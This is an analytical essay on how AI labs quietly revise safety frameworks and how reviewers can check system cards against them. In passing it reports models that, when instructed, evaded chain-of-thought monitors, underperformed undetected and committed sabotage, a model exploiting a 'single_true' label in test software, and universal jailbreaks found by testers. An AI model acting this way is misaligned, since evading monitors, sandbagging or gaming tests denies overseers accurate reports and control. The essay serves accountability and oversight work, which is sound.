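Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but points out that early proposals for such policies included an escape clause in case other developers rushed ahead. He also asked for specifics about who had promised what to whom, and said that few had come forward. Karnofsky's case is stronger on whether the promise was wise, but the critics have the better argument about what Anthropic had promised. A general right to revise a policy is different from a stated condition under which the promise lapses, and a reader of version 2.2 would reasonably have taken the pause to be unconditional.

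Anthropic's new text lets it continue in situations where the old text required it to stop. The main reason is competitors' behavior, which is not evidence that the danger is smaller. The change is therefore drift, even though Anthropic declared it openly and may have been right to make it. No model had yet triggered the pause when the policy changed, and Karnofsky argued for changing it before a crisis. But two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had written that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a lower threshold for automating AI research.

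The public argument about the pause also drew attention away from the rest of the revision. The two-sentence changelog in version 3.0 calls the document a comprehensive rewrite and links to a summary. That summary doesn't mention, for example, that Anthropic had dropped its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also doesn't mention that Anthropic would no longer have to fully reassess a model after a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods.

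### Google DeepMind's missing "2x"

A much smaller edit can also change a threshold substantially. Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research, because such models could bring every other danger sooner. DeepMind revised that threshold's definition in September 2025.

| Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|
| The model "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development | The model "has been used" to accelerate AI development |
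| AI progress is "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" | AI progress is "substantially accelerating" |
| Compared with "2020-2024 rates" | Compared with "historical rates" |

Zhu's study focuses on the removal of the number, from which readers could tell roughly what "substantially" meant. Without it, an outsider can't say whether progress at 1.5 times the old pace, or even 3 times, would cross the threshold. This problem would remain even if DeepMind replied that "e.g." introduces an example, and that Zhu's own rules let a lab change an example without changing the commitment.

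The other two edits are harder to defend as tidying. Version 2.0 covered a model that *could* double the pace of research, even if nobody had yet used it that way. On its face, version 3.0 applies only after the acceleration has happened, so a test alone could no longer show that a model had crossed the threshold, which defeats much of the purpose of a warning threshold.

The new baseline can also shift. As an invented example, suppose AI progress ran at 1 unit a year from 2020 to 2024, 2 units in 2025 and 2.5 units in 2026. Progress in 2026 would be 2.5 times as fast as in 2020–2024, which would clearly have met the old definition. If "historical rates" came to mean the previous year's rate, the 2026 rate would be only 1.25 times the baseline, and DeepMind could call that ordinary growth.

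In its announcement, DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capability levels. Zhu coded the change as partly announced, because the announcement named the right group of commitments but did not indicate that this one had become vaguer. DeepMind may have had a good reason for the change, since there is no agreed way to measure the pace of AI progress. But Zhu found no explanation of the lost figure in DeepMind's account, and without one an outsider should treat the edit as drift. Anthropic's version 3.0 used a threshold of two years of progress in one, which shows that a lab can still write such a threshold with a number and dates, although Anthropic has since revised it too.

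The same revision weakened other commitments. DeepMind used to say it "will" update its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough, through adversarial testing. It now says it "may" update them if it thinks this necessary. The framework also used to name three councils that would oversee decisions, and now refers to an "appropriate governance function". On the strict measure, DeepMind was silent about all 17 of its weakenings and 4 of its 7 strengthenings. In its next revision, in April 2026, DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

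### Changed wording in company reports

Professional investors also miss changes in wording. American companies file annual and quarterly reports with the SEC and tend to reuse most of the previous text. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), the economists Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen measured how closely each report filed from 1995 to 2014 resembled the company's earlier one.

Companies that changed the wording of their reports a lot later had lower share returns than those that changed it little. An investor who bet against the first group and bought the second would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than the usual measures of risk would explain. Changes in the passages about lawsuits, risks and senior executives were especially informative. Large changes also predicted lower profits and even bankruptcies. The share prices of companies that made them hardly reacted when the reports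 came out, although anyone could have compared the old and new texts, but fell in the following months.

*Lazy Prices* suggests that changes to a company's documents can reveal information about it before their consequences are visible, which is encouraging for comparing AI labs' safety frameworks. But it covers thousands of companies and has a common measure of how each one fared, while there are only a dozen safety frameworks and no equivalent of a share price for how safely a lab behaves. Zhu did not test whether labs that quietly weaken a commitment are more likely to break one later.

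A change is also less surprising in a safety framework than in a company filing. A company that rewrites a paragraph it has copied from filing to filing for ten years probably has a reason, often an unpleasant one. AI labs rewrite their frameworks partly because the models and tests keep changing, so a change in the text is weaker evidence of drift. Readers have to check whether each commitment became stronger or weaker. Earlier versions may also be harder to find, because a lab can take down its old frameworks, while the SEC keeps old filings public.

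### Redlines, lists and justifications

California's SB 53 requires a lab to give its reason for a material change, but a lab can give a sincere reason for a revision and still leave many of the changes unidentified. Stelling and colleagues make the related point that without changelogs, outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening.

A *redline* marks every altered word, so it leaves out no changes. Anthropic has published one with every revision of its policy since May 2025 except version 3.0, the largest revision. To test how much a redline adds, Zhu traced all 61 commitments from version 3.0 to version 3.1 (April 2026). Zhu found five material changes, and the redline marked them all. On the strict measure, neither Anthropic's changelog nor the note on its policy page announced two of them. One concerned the use of internal feedback on Anthropic's Risk Reports, and the other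 concerned which unreleased models those reports must cover.

In the note, Anthropic described two "minor updates" that it said did not significantly change the policy's substance, along with smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu classified four of the five changes as weakening the policy. Both descriptions may be fair, because Zhu counts any loss of scope, however small, but only someone with the redline could judge whether they are.

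A redline does not separate important edits from trivial ones or show whether a commitment became stronger or weaker. It is also of little use for a complete rewrite, where nearly every line is new, which may be why Anthropic did not publish one for version 3.0. A list of changed commitments would have been more useful for that version. Zhu's coding sheet contains such a list, with 86 entries.

A longer account of a revision does not necessarily identify more of the changes. On the strict measure, Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and did not identify 67% of the changes, while DeepMind's account of version 3.1 took 358 words and did not identify 48%. Accounts with more separate items tended to identify more of the changes, but the pattern is weak because there were only eight revisions. The difference between lists (61% of changes not identified) and prose (70%)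 could be chance.

Zhu therefore proposes that the law require labs to list each material change to a commitment, along with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Readers with both versions can already find the wording changes in a few minutes with a word processor. The main benefit of the list is that the lab has to say what it thinks it changed, and readers can check that account for omissions, which they can't do with a sentence that only gives a reason. If a lab lists twelve changes and a reader finds a thirteenth that weakens a safeguard, the omission is evidence against the lab.

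Existing duties do not seem to have had this effect. The strict silent rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law failed, and some of the companies may not be subject to it. A lab could also comply with a duty to list changes while hiding one serious weakening among a hundred punctuation corrections. Requiring labs to state whether each material change strengthens or weakens the framework would make that harder.

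Anthropic already does some of this for related documents. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists five areas in which the Responsible Scaling Policy had changed since the previous report. Anthropic also keeps a Roadmap of safety goals, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the dated wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. In October 2026, for instance, Anthropic marked as complete a goal to build an automated system that finds weaknesses in its safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its *bug bounty*, a program that pays people to find such weaknesses. The February wording is still there, so readers can see that the goal referred to the participants' "current" abilities and ask whether comparing the system with bounties run from April to September was a fair test.

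### Conduct that leaves no mark on the text

Even a complete list of changes describes only what a lab has promised. In the second version of Anthropic's policy, the time allowed between full rounds of testing rose from three months to six. A reader comparing the two texts would not learn that Anthropic had just missed the three-month deadline by three days, or that its tests in one area were not designed to establish a safety margin that the old policy required and the new one dropped. Both lapses are public because Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and published the results. It judged that they posed minimal risk, which is plausible for a delay of three days. Still, it is informative that in both cases Anthropic fell short of the policy before relaxing it.

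Most changes in conduct never appear in a framework's text. In August 2026 Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring of its models at about 20% of computing power. OpenAI could later cut that to 5% without editing its framework, which sets no figure. Labs also describe important safeguards outside their frameworks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a web page from November 18, 2026, describes how the company contains models during research, monitors them in internal use and responds to incidents. A reviewer who saved only the Preparedness Framework would have no baseline for spotting changes to these descriptions.

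For the same reason, a reviewer should check the labs' own websites before treating any list of versions as complete. The newest document in Zhu's collection dates from July 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August. Version 3.4 of July 8 was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on December 2.

Anthropic's conduct had changed considerably by then. On November 30, it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In an essay from the same month, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the risk of losing control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

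Anthropic was evidently willing to pause nine months after it gave up its unconditional promise to do so. Comparing versions of its framework would have suggested otherwise, because the last major revision had made a pause less likely and no later version announced one. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated that Anthropic can pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which also leaves it free to decide when the pause ends.

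## Checking a system card against the safety framework

A system card is usually the first public account of how a lab applied its safety framework to a particular model, so an outsider can check one document against the other. It is best to read the framework first, because someone who starts with the card will tend to check what it contains and overlook what the lab left out.

### The procedure

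The reviewer needs the version of the framework that applied on release day and a copy of the card from the same day. Labs edit cards after release, so the reviewer also needs later copies and any change log.

Labs normally state in the card the risk level they gave the model in each area, such as biology or cybersecurity. The reviewer lists everything the framework requires at that level and copies any conditions word for word. The requirements may be in different parts of the framework. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, one table lists the safeguards for each level, another lists extra steps for abilities that OpenAI is still studying, and the company's promises about what it will publish come several pages later.

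The reviewer then looks for each requirement in the card, quotes the relevant passage and gives it one of four marks.

| Mark | What the reviewer found in the card |
|---|---|
| **Met** | A description of the required step, specific enough to match the requirement |
| **Not met** | Evidence that the lab did less than the framework requires |
| **Reinterpreted** | An argument that the requirement does not apply, based on a condition or definition that the framework does not plainly contain |
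| **Absent** | Nothing about the requirement, or too little to tell |

The card is the lab's own account, so "met" means only that the lab reports having taken the step. If a requirement is marked "absent", the lab may have covered it in another document or may never have promised to report on it. The reviewer should search the lab's other publications and ask the lab before treating the gap as evidence of drift.

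### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguard

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. A High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests. OpenAI therefore applied the High level as a precaution.

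| What the framework requires | What OpenAI reported in the card | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Security controls** that meet the High standard | Access controls, hardened infrastructure and monitoring, but no comparison with the standard | Absent |
| **Safeguards against misuse** that meet the High standard, for external deployment | Training to refuse harmful requests, automated monitoring, account bans and identity checks, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found sufficient | Met |
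| **Safeguards against misalignment** that meet the High standard, for large-scale internal deployment | Monitoring that fell short of what a formal safeguards report would need, and an argument that the requirement did not apply | Reinterpreted |
| **Help for cyberdefense** | Free use of a security tool for some open-source projects, and other programs | Met |
| **Publication** of test results, safeguards and the reasons for release | All three | Met |

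The mark for misuse safeguards depends on OpenAI's judgment. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for *universal jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get past a safeguard on many different requests, and found six that worked on every example. The UK's AI Security Institute built another in about 10 hours. OpenAI accepted the remaining risk partly because attackers would still face monitoring and bans. The framework leaves that decision to OpenAI, so these results do not show a breach, even if an outsider would have decided differently.

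The security passage refers to protecting the model weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", a product whose system card dates from July 2025, so OpenAI seems to have reused text from an earlier card. The controls may still have been excellent, but copied text would look the same if the lab had stopped applying them.

The dispute is about *misalignment*, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, for instance by sabotaging their research or copying itself elsewhere. Under its framework, OpenAI must "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" at the High level. In the card, OpenAI wrote that it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, which did not protect against harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report". In a note, OpenAI then called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said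 it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that combines High cyber capability with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group argued OpenAI should have clarified the rules before the release, even if they were unclear. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

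OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. The framework's table lists risks in one column and safeguards in another, and the risk column mentions long-range autonomy. According to that column, a model that had this ability and could also bypass OpenAI's controls might compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. If the safeguard exists to address that risk, a model without long-range autonomy might not need it.

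But the critics' reading is better, because the safeguards column already contains conditions, such as "for external deployment" and "for large-scale internal deployment", and a reader would expect any further condition to appear there too. At least one outsider read the framework as the critics do long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of High cyber capability. The post included the qualifier "probably", which slightly supports OpenAI's claim of ambiguity.

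OpenAI published its reading of the framework on release day, before the Midas Project complained, which is better than publishing it in response. But OpenAI's staff were already using the model by then, and the note cites no earlier document with the same reading. "Reinterpreted" is therefore the safest mark, though a reviewer who finds the framework's text clear could reasonably choose "not met".

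Another passage in the framework might help show when OpenAI adopted its reading. It lists a "misalignment" safeguards report as a potential response when a model is High in any tracked area, but it appears in the entry on long-range autonomy, so it has the same ambiguity. OpenAI had treated models as High in biology since ChatGPT agent, and a reviewer could ask whether it prepared such reports for them. If it didn't, it was probably following the narrow reading months before GPT-5.3-Codex. If it did, its position in February was new.

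Even on OpenAI's reading, the evidence was thin. The company acknowledged in the card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a public test of command-line tasks. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had topped global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI wrote that the cyber results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours.

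OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but it did not assume long-range autonomy, even though it could measure autonomy less well. The framework does not require the same caution in both cases. However, OpenAI's case for omitting the safeguard relied partly on what the model was unable to do. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was much better at sabotage than earlier models, and noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability. Apollo's tests were short and told the model to commit sabotage, so they do not show that it would have done so unprompted or escaped detection.

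### GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and the missing risk tiers

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 in May 2026, then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026. None of the three models' system cards mentioned the new framework's risk tiers, which run from 1 to 3. The Midas Project was particularly concerned that OpenAI had published no assessment of *loss of control*, the risk that humans become unable to direct, change or shut down a model.

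In its framework, OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that when a model launches, it publishes "details of these assessments" in the system card or elsewhere. It does not expressly promise to publish the tier, and harmful manipulation has no numbered tiers. This wording is weaker than Nolan and Forlini's description of the framework as a promise to give every model a tier in each of four risk areas.

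Leaving out the tiers deprives readers of more information for some risks than for others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the levels of the older Preparedness Framework, and some of these have almost the same definitions as the new tiers.

| Risk | What OpenAI reported about Astra | Can a reader work out the tier? |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattacks** | Critical | Yes, Tier 3, which has nearly the same definition |
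| **Biological and chemical weapons** | High safeguards, with scores short of the preliminary thresholds for Critical on four tests | Probably Tier 2 |
| **Loss of control** | Tests of deception, obedience to restrictions and ability to evade monitoring | No |

To reach Tier 2 for loss of control, a model must roughly match a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and "reliably evade detection" across a variety of tests. It must also be able to evade monitoring of its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests undetected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. The card contains strong evidence on one part of the definition, but a reader can't tell whether OpenAI counts succeeding sometimes as evading detection "reliably", or which tier it would choose.

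OpenAI again said that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The framework's role explains why the cards use the older levels, but the framework has no category for loss of control as a whole. It covers one route to loss of control, AI self-improvement. OpenAI reported that Astra scored below its indicative threshold for High on a test of that ability.

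OpenAI could also argue that a tier for loss of control was not "practicable". The governance framework describes most of these tiers as exploratory, and Stelling and colleagues found that measures against loss of control were badly underdeveloped across the industry. But if that was its reason, OpenAI could have said so in one sentence. The allegation is weak where a reader can infer the tier, but much stronger for loss of control, which a reviewer should mark "absent".

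The change log in an October 20 copy of the Astra card has six entries, the last from September 29. OpenAI had corrected some health scores, clarified its alignment tests and added material on related models and products, but no entry added a risk tier. Before concluding that OpenAI broke its promise, a reviewer should also look for a separate report, because the framework allows OpenAI to publish the details outside the card.

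### Grok Code Fast 1 and the limit on lying

A numerical limit removes some of these arguments. xAI set a limit on lying and a week later released Grok Code Fast 1, which clearly exceeded it. The only dispute was whether the limit covered a coding model. Gallagher mentions no exemption for coding models, so the mark is "reinterpreted" at best.

xAI may be right that a test of honesty is a poor guide to the safety of a coding tool. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in models that act on a computer than in models that only talk. In either case, xAI could have written an exemption or a separate limit for coding models when it set the rule, and a week is very little time for new evidence to justify one.

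A reviewer should take figures from the lab's own card, because a secondhand account can leave their meaning unclear. Gallagher reports that a later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had an "honesty rate" of 49%, which she describes as just under the 50% threshold. But the threshold was a limit on lying, so the comparison makes sense only if the model lied 49% of the time. If it told the truth 49% of the time, it might have been over the limit.

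If 49% was the rate of lying, xAI stayed under its limit by one percentage point. On a test with 1,000 independent questions, chance alone would typically move a score near 50% by about 1.6 points, so a second run could easily have exceeded the limit. A lab that sets a numerical limit should therefore say in advance how many times it will run the test and which result will count.

### What makes a reported test usable

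Many numbers in system cards are of little use to outsiders because a score depends on the test set-up. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 72% of the security company Irregular's challenges in finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 80% for the older GPT-5.2-thinking. But Irregular ran GPT-5.2-thinking in different software, so the newer model may not have been worse. Readers know about the difference only because OpenAI described the set-up.

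Researchers have proposed several standards for such descriptions. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) recommends that labs state the benchmark, scoring method and prompting behind each score. It also recommends that they name any outside evaluator, link to its assessment of the exact version tested, and tell readers how to challenge a result. A fixed form makes omissions easy to see. When Dhar and colleagues filled one in for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, they had nothing to enter under safety tests or outside assessments.

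Another standard, STREAM, is for reporting tests in AI model reports. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compares it with 14 other formats and tools. The paper classifies STREAM as partly covering what a report should contain, but not covering detailed records of test runs or descriptions of the benchmarks. A lab could therefore follow STREAM without giving outsiders the logs they would need to check a score.

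Reuel and colleagues also built a database of about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. Some settings may be missing only because nobody copied them into the database, and the figures cover AI benchmarks in general, not just safety tests. Still, they are a good reason not to rely on a small change in one lab's score.

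A description of the test is not enough if the lab can decide afterwards which scores count as dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to set "indicative thresholds" before it runs its automated tests. Outsiders can confirm this only if OpenAI publishes the thresholds before testing. The text of the GPT-5.3-Codex card gives no figures for the three cyber thresholds that the model passed.

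The margin between a model that needed the stricter safeguards and one that did not may have been very small, if CVE-Bench decided the matter. OpenAI used this test, which measures how often a model can break into web applications with known flaws, to assess consistency. It had decided that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough to count as High. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded 87% of the time and GPT-5.3-Codex 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the two models were only about three successes apart in 102 attempts.

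OpenAI published more numbers for Astra. For example, after consulting 14 outside experts, it set a preliminary threshold of 0.60 for predicting how mutations affect a particular human protein. Astra's highest score was 0.40. OpenAI expects to change these thresholds as it learns more. A reviewer should record them now, because a later increase would deserve an explanation, especially if the next model scored between the old threshold and the new one.

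Readers also need labs to run the same tests from one release to the next. OpenAI used three cyber benchmarks for GPT-5.3-Codex in February and six different ones for Astra in September. It had good reason to retire some of the February benchmarks, because recent models solved nearly everything in them and there was little difference left between their scores. OpenAI also ran the new tests on Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can compare those two models, but they can't compare Astra directly with GPT-5.3-Codex.

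OpenAI handled the change better in biology. It reported Astra's results on two tests it was retiring and explained what was wrong with them. In one, a model had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some trial versions of Astra worked out the number from a label in the test software that included "single_true". Astra scored far below the old threshold on both tests, so readers have little reason to suspect that OpenAI dropped them because the model had done too well.

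A useful card also includes results that make the lab look bad, and both OpenAI cards contain several. For GPT-5.3-Codex, testers reported 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block harmful material. For Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it, which makes the model harder to monitor. Including these results makes the rest of the test results more credible. But they are about the model's behavior, and a lab can be frank about that without disclosing that it skipped a required step.

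### A long, candid card that leaves a question open

Readers can't use the Astra card's account of internal deployment to check compliance with one of the strictest requirements in the Preparedness Framework. When a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level, which the framework did not yet contain as of April 2025.

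On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It confirmed the rating on September 1 and released the model two days later. To check the requirement, a reviewer needs to know when OpenAI specified the new safeguards and whether it stopped developing Astra until it had done so.

The card's section on internal deployment describes encryption of the model, monitoring of its use and new alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI also says it paused "workloads that were not compliant" with the safeguards until they complied. The section doesn't give the pauses' start dates, their length or the amount of work affected. OpenAI may have halted all development, as the framework requires, or stopped only some and continued the rest while it wrote the new rules. The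 right mark is "absent" because the card is consistent with both.

When the duty began is also debatable. OpenAI could say that the framework required a halt only from September 1, when it concluded that Astra was Critical. But OpenAI writes in the governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. If it followed that practice with Astra, the duty began in early August.

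A reader who looked only at the card's quality would probably be reassured, because OpenAI discloses bad results, explains the limits of its tests and corrects its mistakes. But the question about the halt remains unanswered, and a reader is unlikely to think of it without the framework's requirements at hand.

### When a card discloses a lapse

The sentence about non-compliant workloads is a partial disclosure, since it shows that some of OpenAI's work with Astra did not meet the new safeguards when they took effect. This may have been unavoidable because work that began before a rule existed will often fail to meet it, so the sentence is not an admission that OpenAI broke the framework.

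OpenAI denies that it broke any commitment with GPT-5.3-Codex, but in the model's system card it disclosed both facts on which the allegation depends: its internal monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report, and readers might think the framework required such safeguards. Both appear in a late section on internal deployment. In the introduction, OpenAI wrote only that it was "activating the associated safeguards", so someone who read no further would have marked the requirement "met".

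Without those disclosures, the Midas Project would have had much less evidence. It could have pointed out that the card described no misalignment safeguards for internal use, and OpenAI could have replied that it does not publish everything it does. Being specific exposed OpenAI to a public accusation of breaking the law, and other labs may conclude that vagueness is safer. Reviewers can weaken that incentive by pursuing an unexplained gap in one lab's card as persistently as an openly disclosed gap in another's.

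## Models and updates that no system card describes

Checking a system card against a lab's safety framework works only for models that have a card. Labs sometimes release a model first and publish its card later. They also change models after publishing the card, and they use new models internally before announcing them. In each case, a lab could drift from its commitments without its published cards showing it.

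### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a card. On April 9, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the card was still missing, a week after a spokesperson had called it "forthcoming". Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish a safety report for every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art, and had made similar promises to the G7 and at a summit in Seoul. The promises, as Nolan and Kahn quote them, set no deadline, so Google could answer that the report was on its way. It also said it had tested the model before release. Earlier that year, OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research model weeks late.

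Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish this report by the day they release a new or substantially modified model. Google's next disputed release came six weeks after that rule took effect.

On February 12, 2026, Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that spends more computing power on each answer. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), from the same month, covers the upgrade's performance in mathematics, coding, physics and chemistry but contains no safety results. Yet under version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google conducts a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

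Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further tests and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google said the framework did not require these tests but that the company would share the results shortly.

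A week after the upgrade, Google released a new model. The announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, described it as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the Deep Think results. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, now uses the new model's name for the February 12 release. Subscribers had therefore used the new model for seven days before Google published a card for it.

Google's first reply had some basis, because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the new model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro". But the framework's rule depended on performance, not on the model's name, and an increase that more than doubles a score is hard to call immaterial.

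In the card, Google reported a full evaluation that focused on Deep Think mode. The model had reached none of the framework's critical levels, though it had improved at AI research tasks and at recognizing details of its own situation. These results are reassuring, but the card doesn't say when the tests were done. Google may have finished them before February 12 and only published them late, or subscribers may have had a much stronger model before Google knew how dangerous it was. The card also omits the model's training compute, so readers can't tell from the card whether SB 53 covered the model.

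Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were missing the point because anyone could get similar results by using more computing power on an existing model. He argued that labs should therefore test every model with large amounts of computing power. He made these comments, which the blogger thezvi quotes, when people still believed that the upgrade ran on the old model. The blogger replied that if Brown was right, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro that way from the start, and that if Google's method was better than what outsiders could build, the method needed its own tests.

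In April, Google changed the rule in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A later version of a model now needs a full reassessment only if its performance has materially increased *and* Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Version 3.0 included that possibility only as the reason for the rule. The new wording fits the position Google took in February, so Google may have reinterpreted the rule first and rewritten it afterward. Its changelog mentions only "more detail on our risk management process". Version 3.1 also has one improvement that addresses Brown's concern, since Google now tries to account for computing power at the time of use when it tests models.

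To find missing cards, a reviewer needs a list of releases that doesn't come from the lab's list of cards. Launch announcements and the model names in a lab's *API*, the interface through which other software uses its models, are good sources. The reviewer can then check whether each release has a card and whether the lab published cards for similar releases. For example, Google DeepMind's card index, *Model cards*, includes a separate card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think from August 2025, which makes the absence of one in February more informative. The dates in the index are labeled "Updated", so the reviewer can't use them to prove when a card first appeared and should save a copy of the index on each release day.

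### Changes after release

A system card published on time can still go out of date, because a lab can retrain the model, change its hidden instructions, loosen a filter or send some questions to a cheaper model, all under the same product name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, call such a change a silent update if it materially affects what users experience and the lab does not disclose it. This is similar to revising a policy without announcing it.

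A system card describes what users get only if there is a *chain of custody*, a checkable link between the model the lab tested and the one it serves. The term comes from criminal cases, where each person who handles a piece of evidence signs for it so that the court knows it is the one the police collected.

Abraham and Bucknall looked for such a chain at nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They scored each company on 29 questions about matters such as version names, changelogs and safety tests. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, or 44%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

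| What Abraham and Bucknall looked for | Companies |
|---|---|
| **Dated or versioned model names** in the API | 9 of 9 |
| **Safety results** with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| **A central list** showing which version each general name currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
| **The exact version tested**, named in the safety document | 1 of 9 (Anthropic, in part) |
| **A way to confirm** that the served model is the tested one | 0 of 9 |

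In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but its API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". OpenAI does not specify in the card which dated version it tested. Developers can also change a model while keeping its name. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and its release notes list ten successive versions under that name over 19 months.

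Anthropic came closest to a full chain. It wrote in the Claude Opus 4.7 card that it had tested the final version, but some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a cautious way to estimate danger, but it means not every score describes the model people use.

One person did all the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence without rescoring it, so small differences between companies' scores mean little. The zero in the last row is more reliable because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. But it shows only that outsiders can't check the link, not that any lab has served an untested model, and an unannounced update can even make a model safer.

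Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a hash, so an evaluator can later confirm that the version is the same. Such labels would help less with a model whose weights are secret, because outsiders couldn't calculate the hash and would have to trust the lab's label. But to hide a change, the lab would have to publish a false label, which is riskier than saying nothing.

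In place of vague terms such as "material" change, Abraham and Bucknall propose three more definite triggers.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the lab must do |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Test scores shift by more than a set amount, refusals change significantly, or a new dangerous ability appears | Repeat the full evaluation |
| **Behavior** | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
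| **Component** | The lab changes the hidden instructions, filters, routing, tools or similar parts | Log the change within a fixed period |

Any sensible capability threshold would have covered the Deep Think upgrade. The component trigger is the easiest to enforce because it requires no measurement, but labs may adjust components so often that important entries get lost among trivial ones. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. They also expect some labs to optimize for the fixed prompts while behavior changes on other prompts. Changing the prompts regularly, or keeping some secret, would reduce this gaming.

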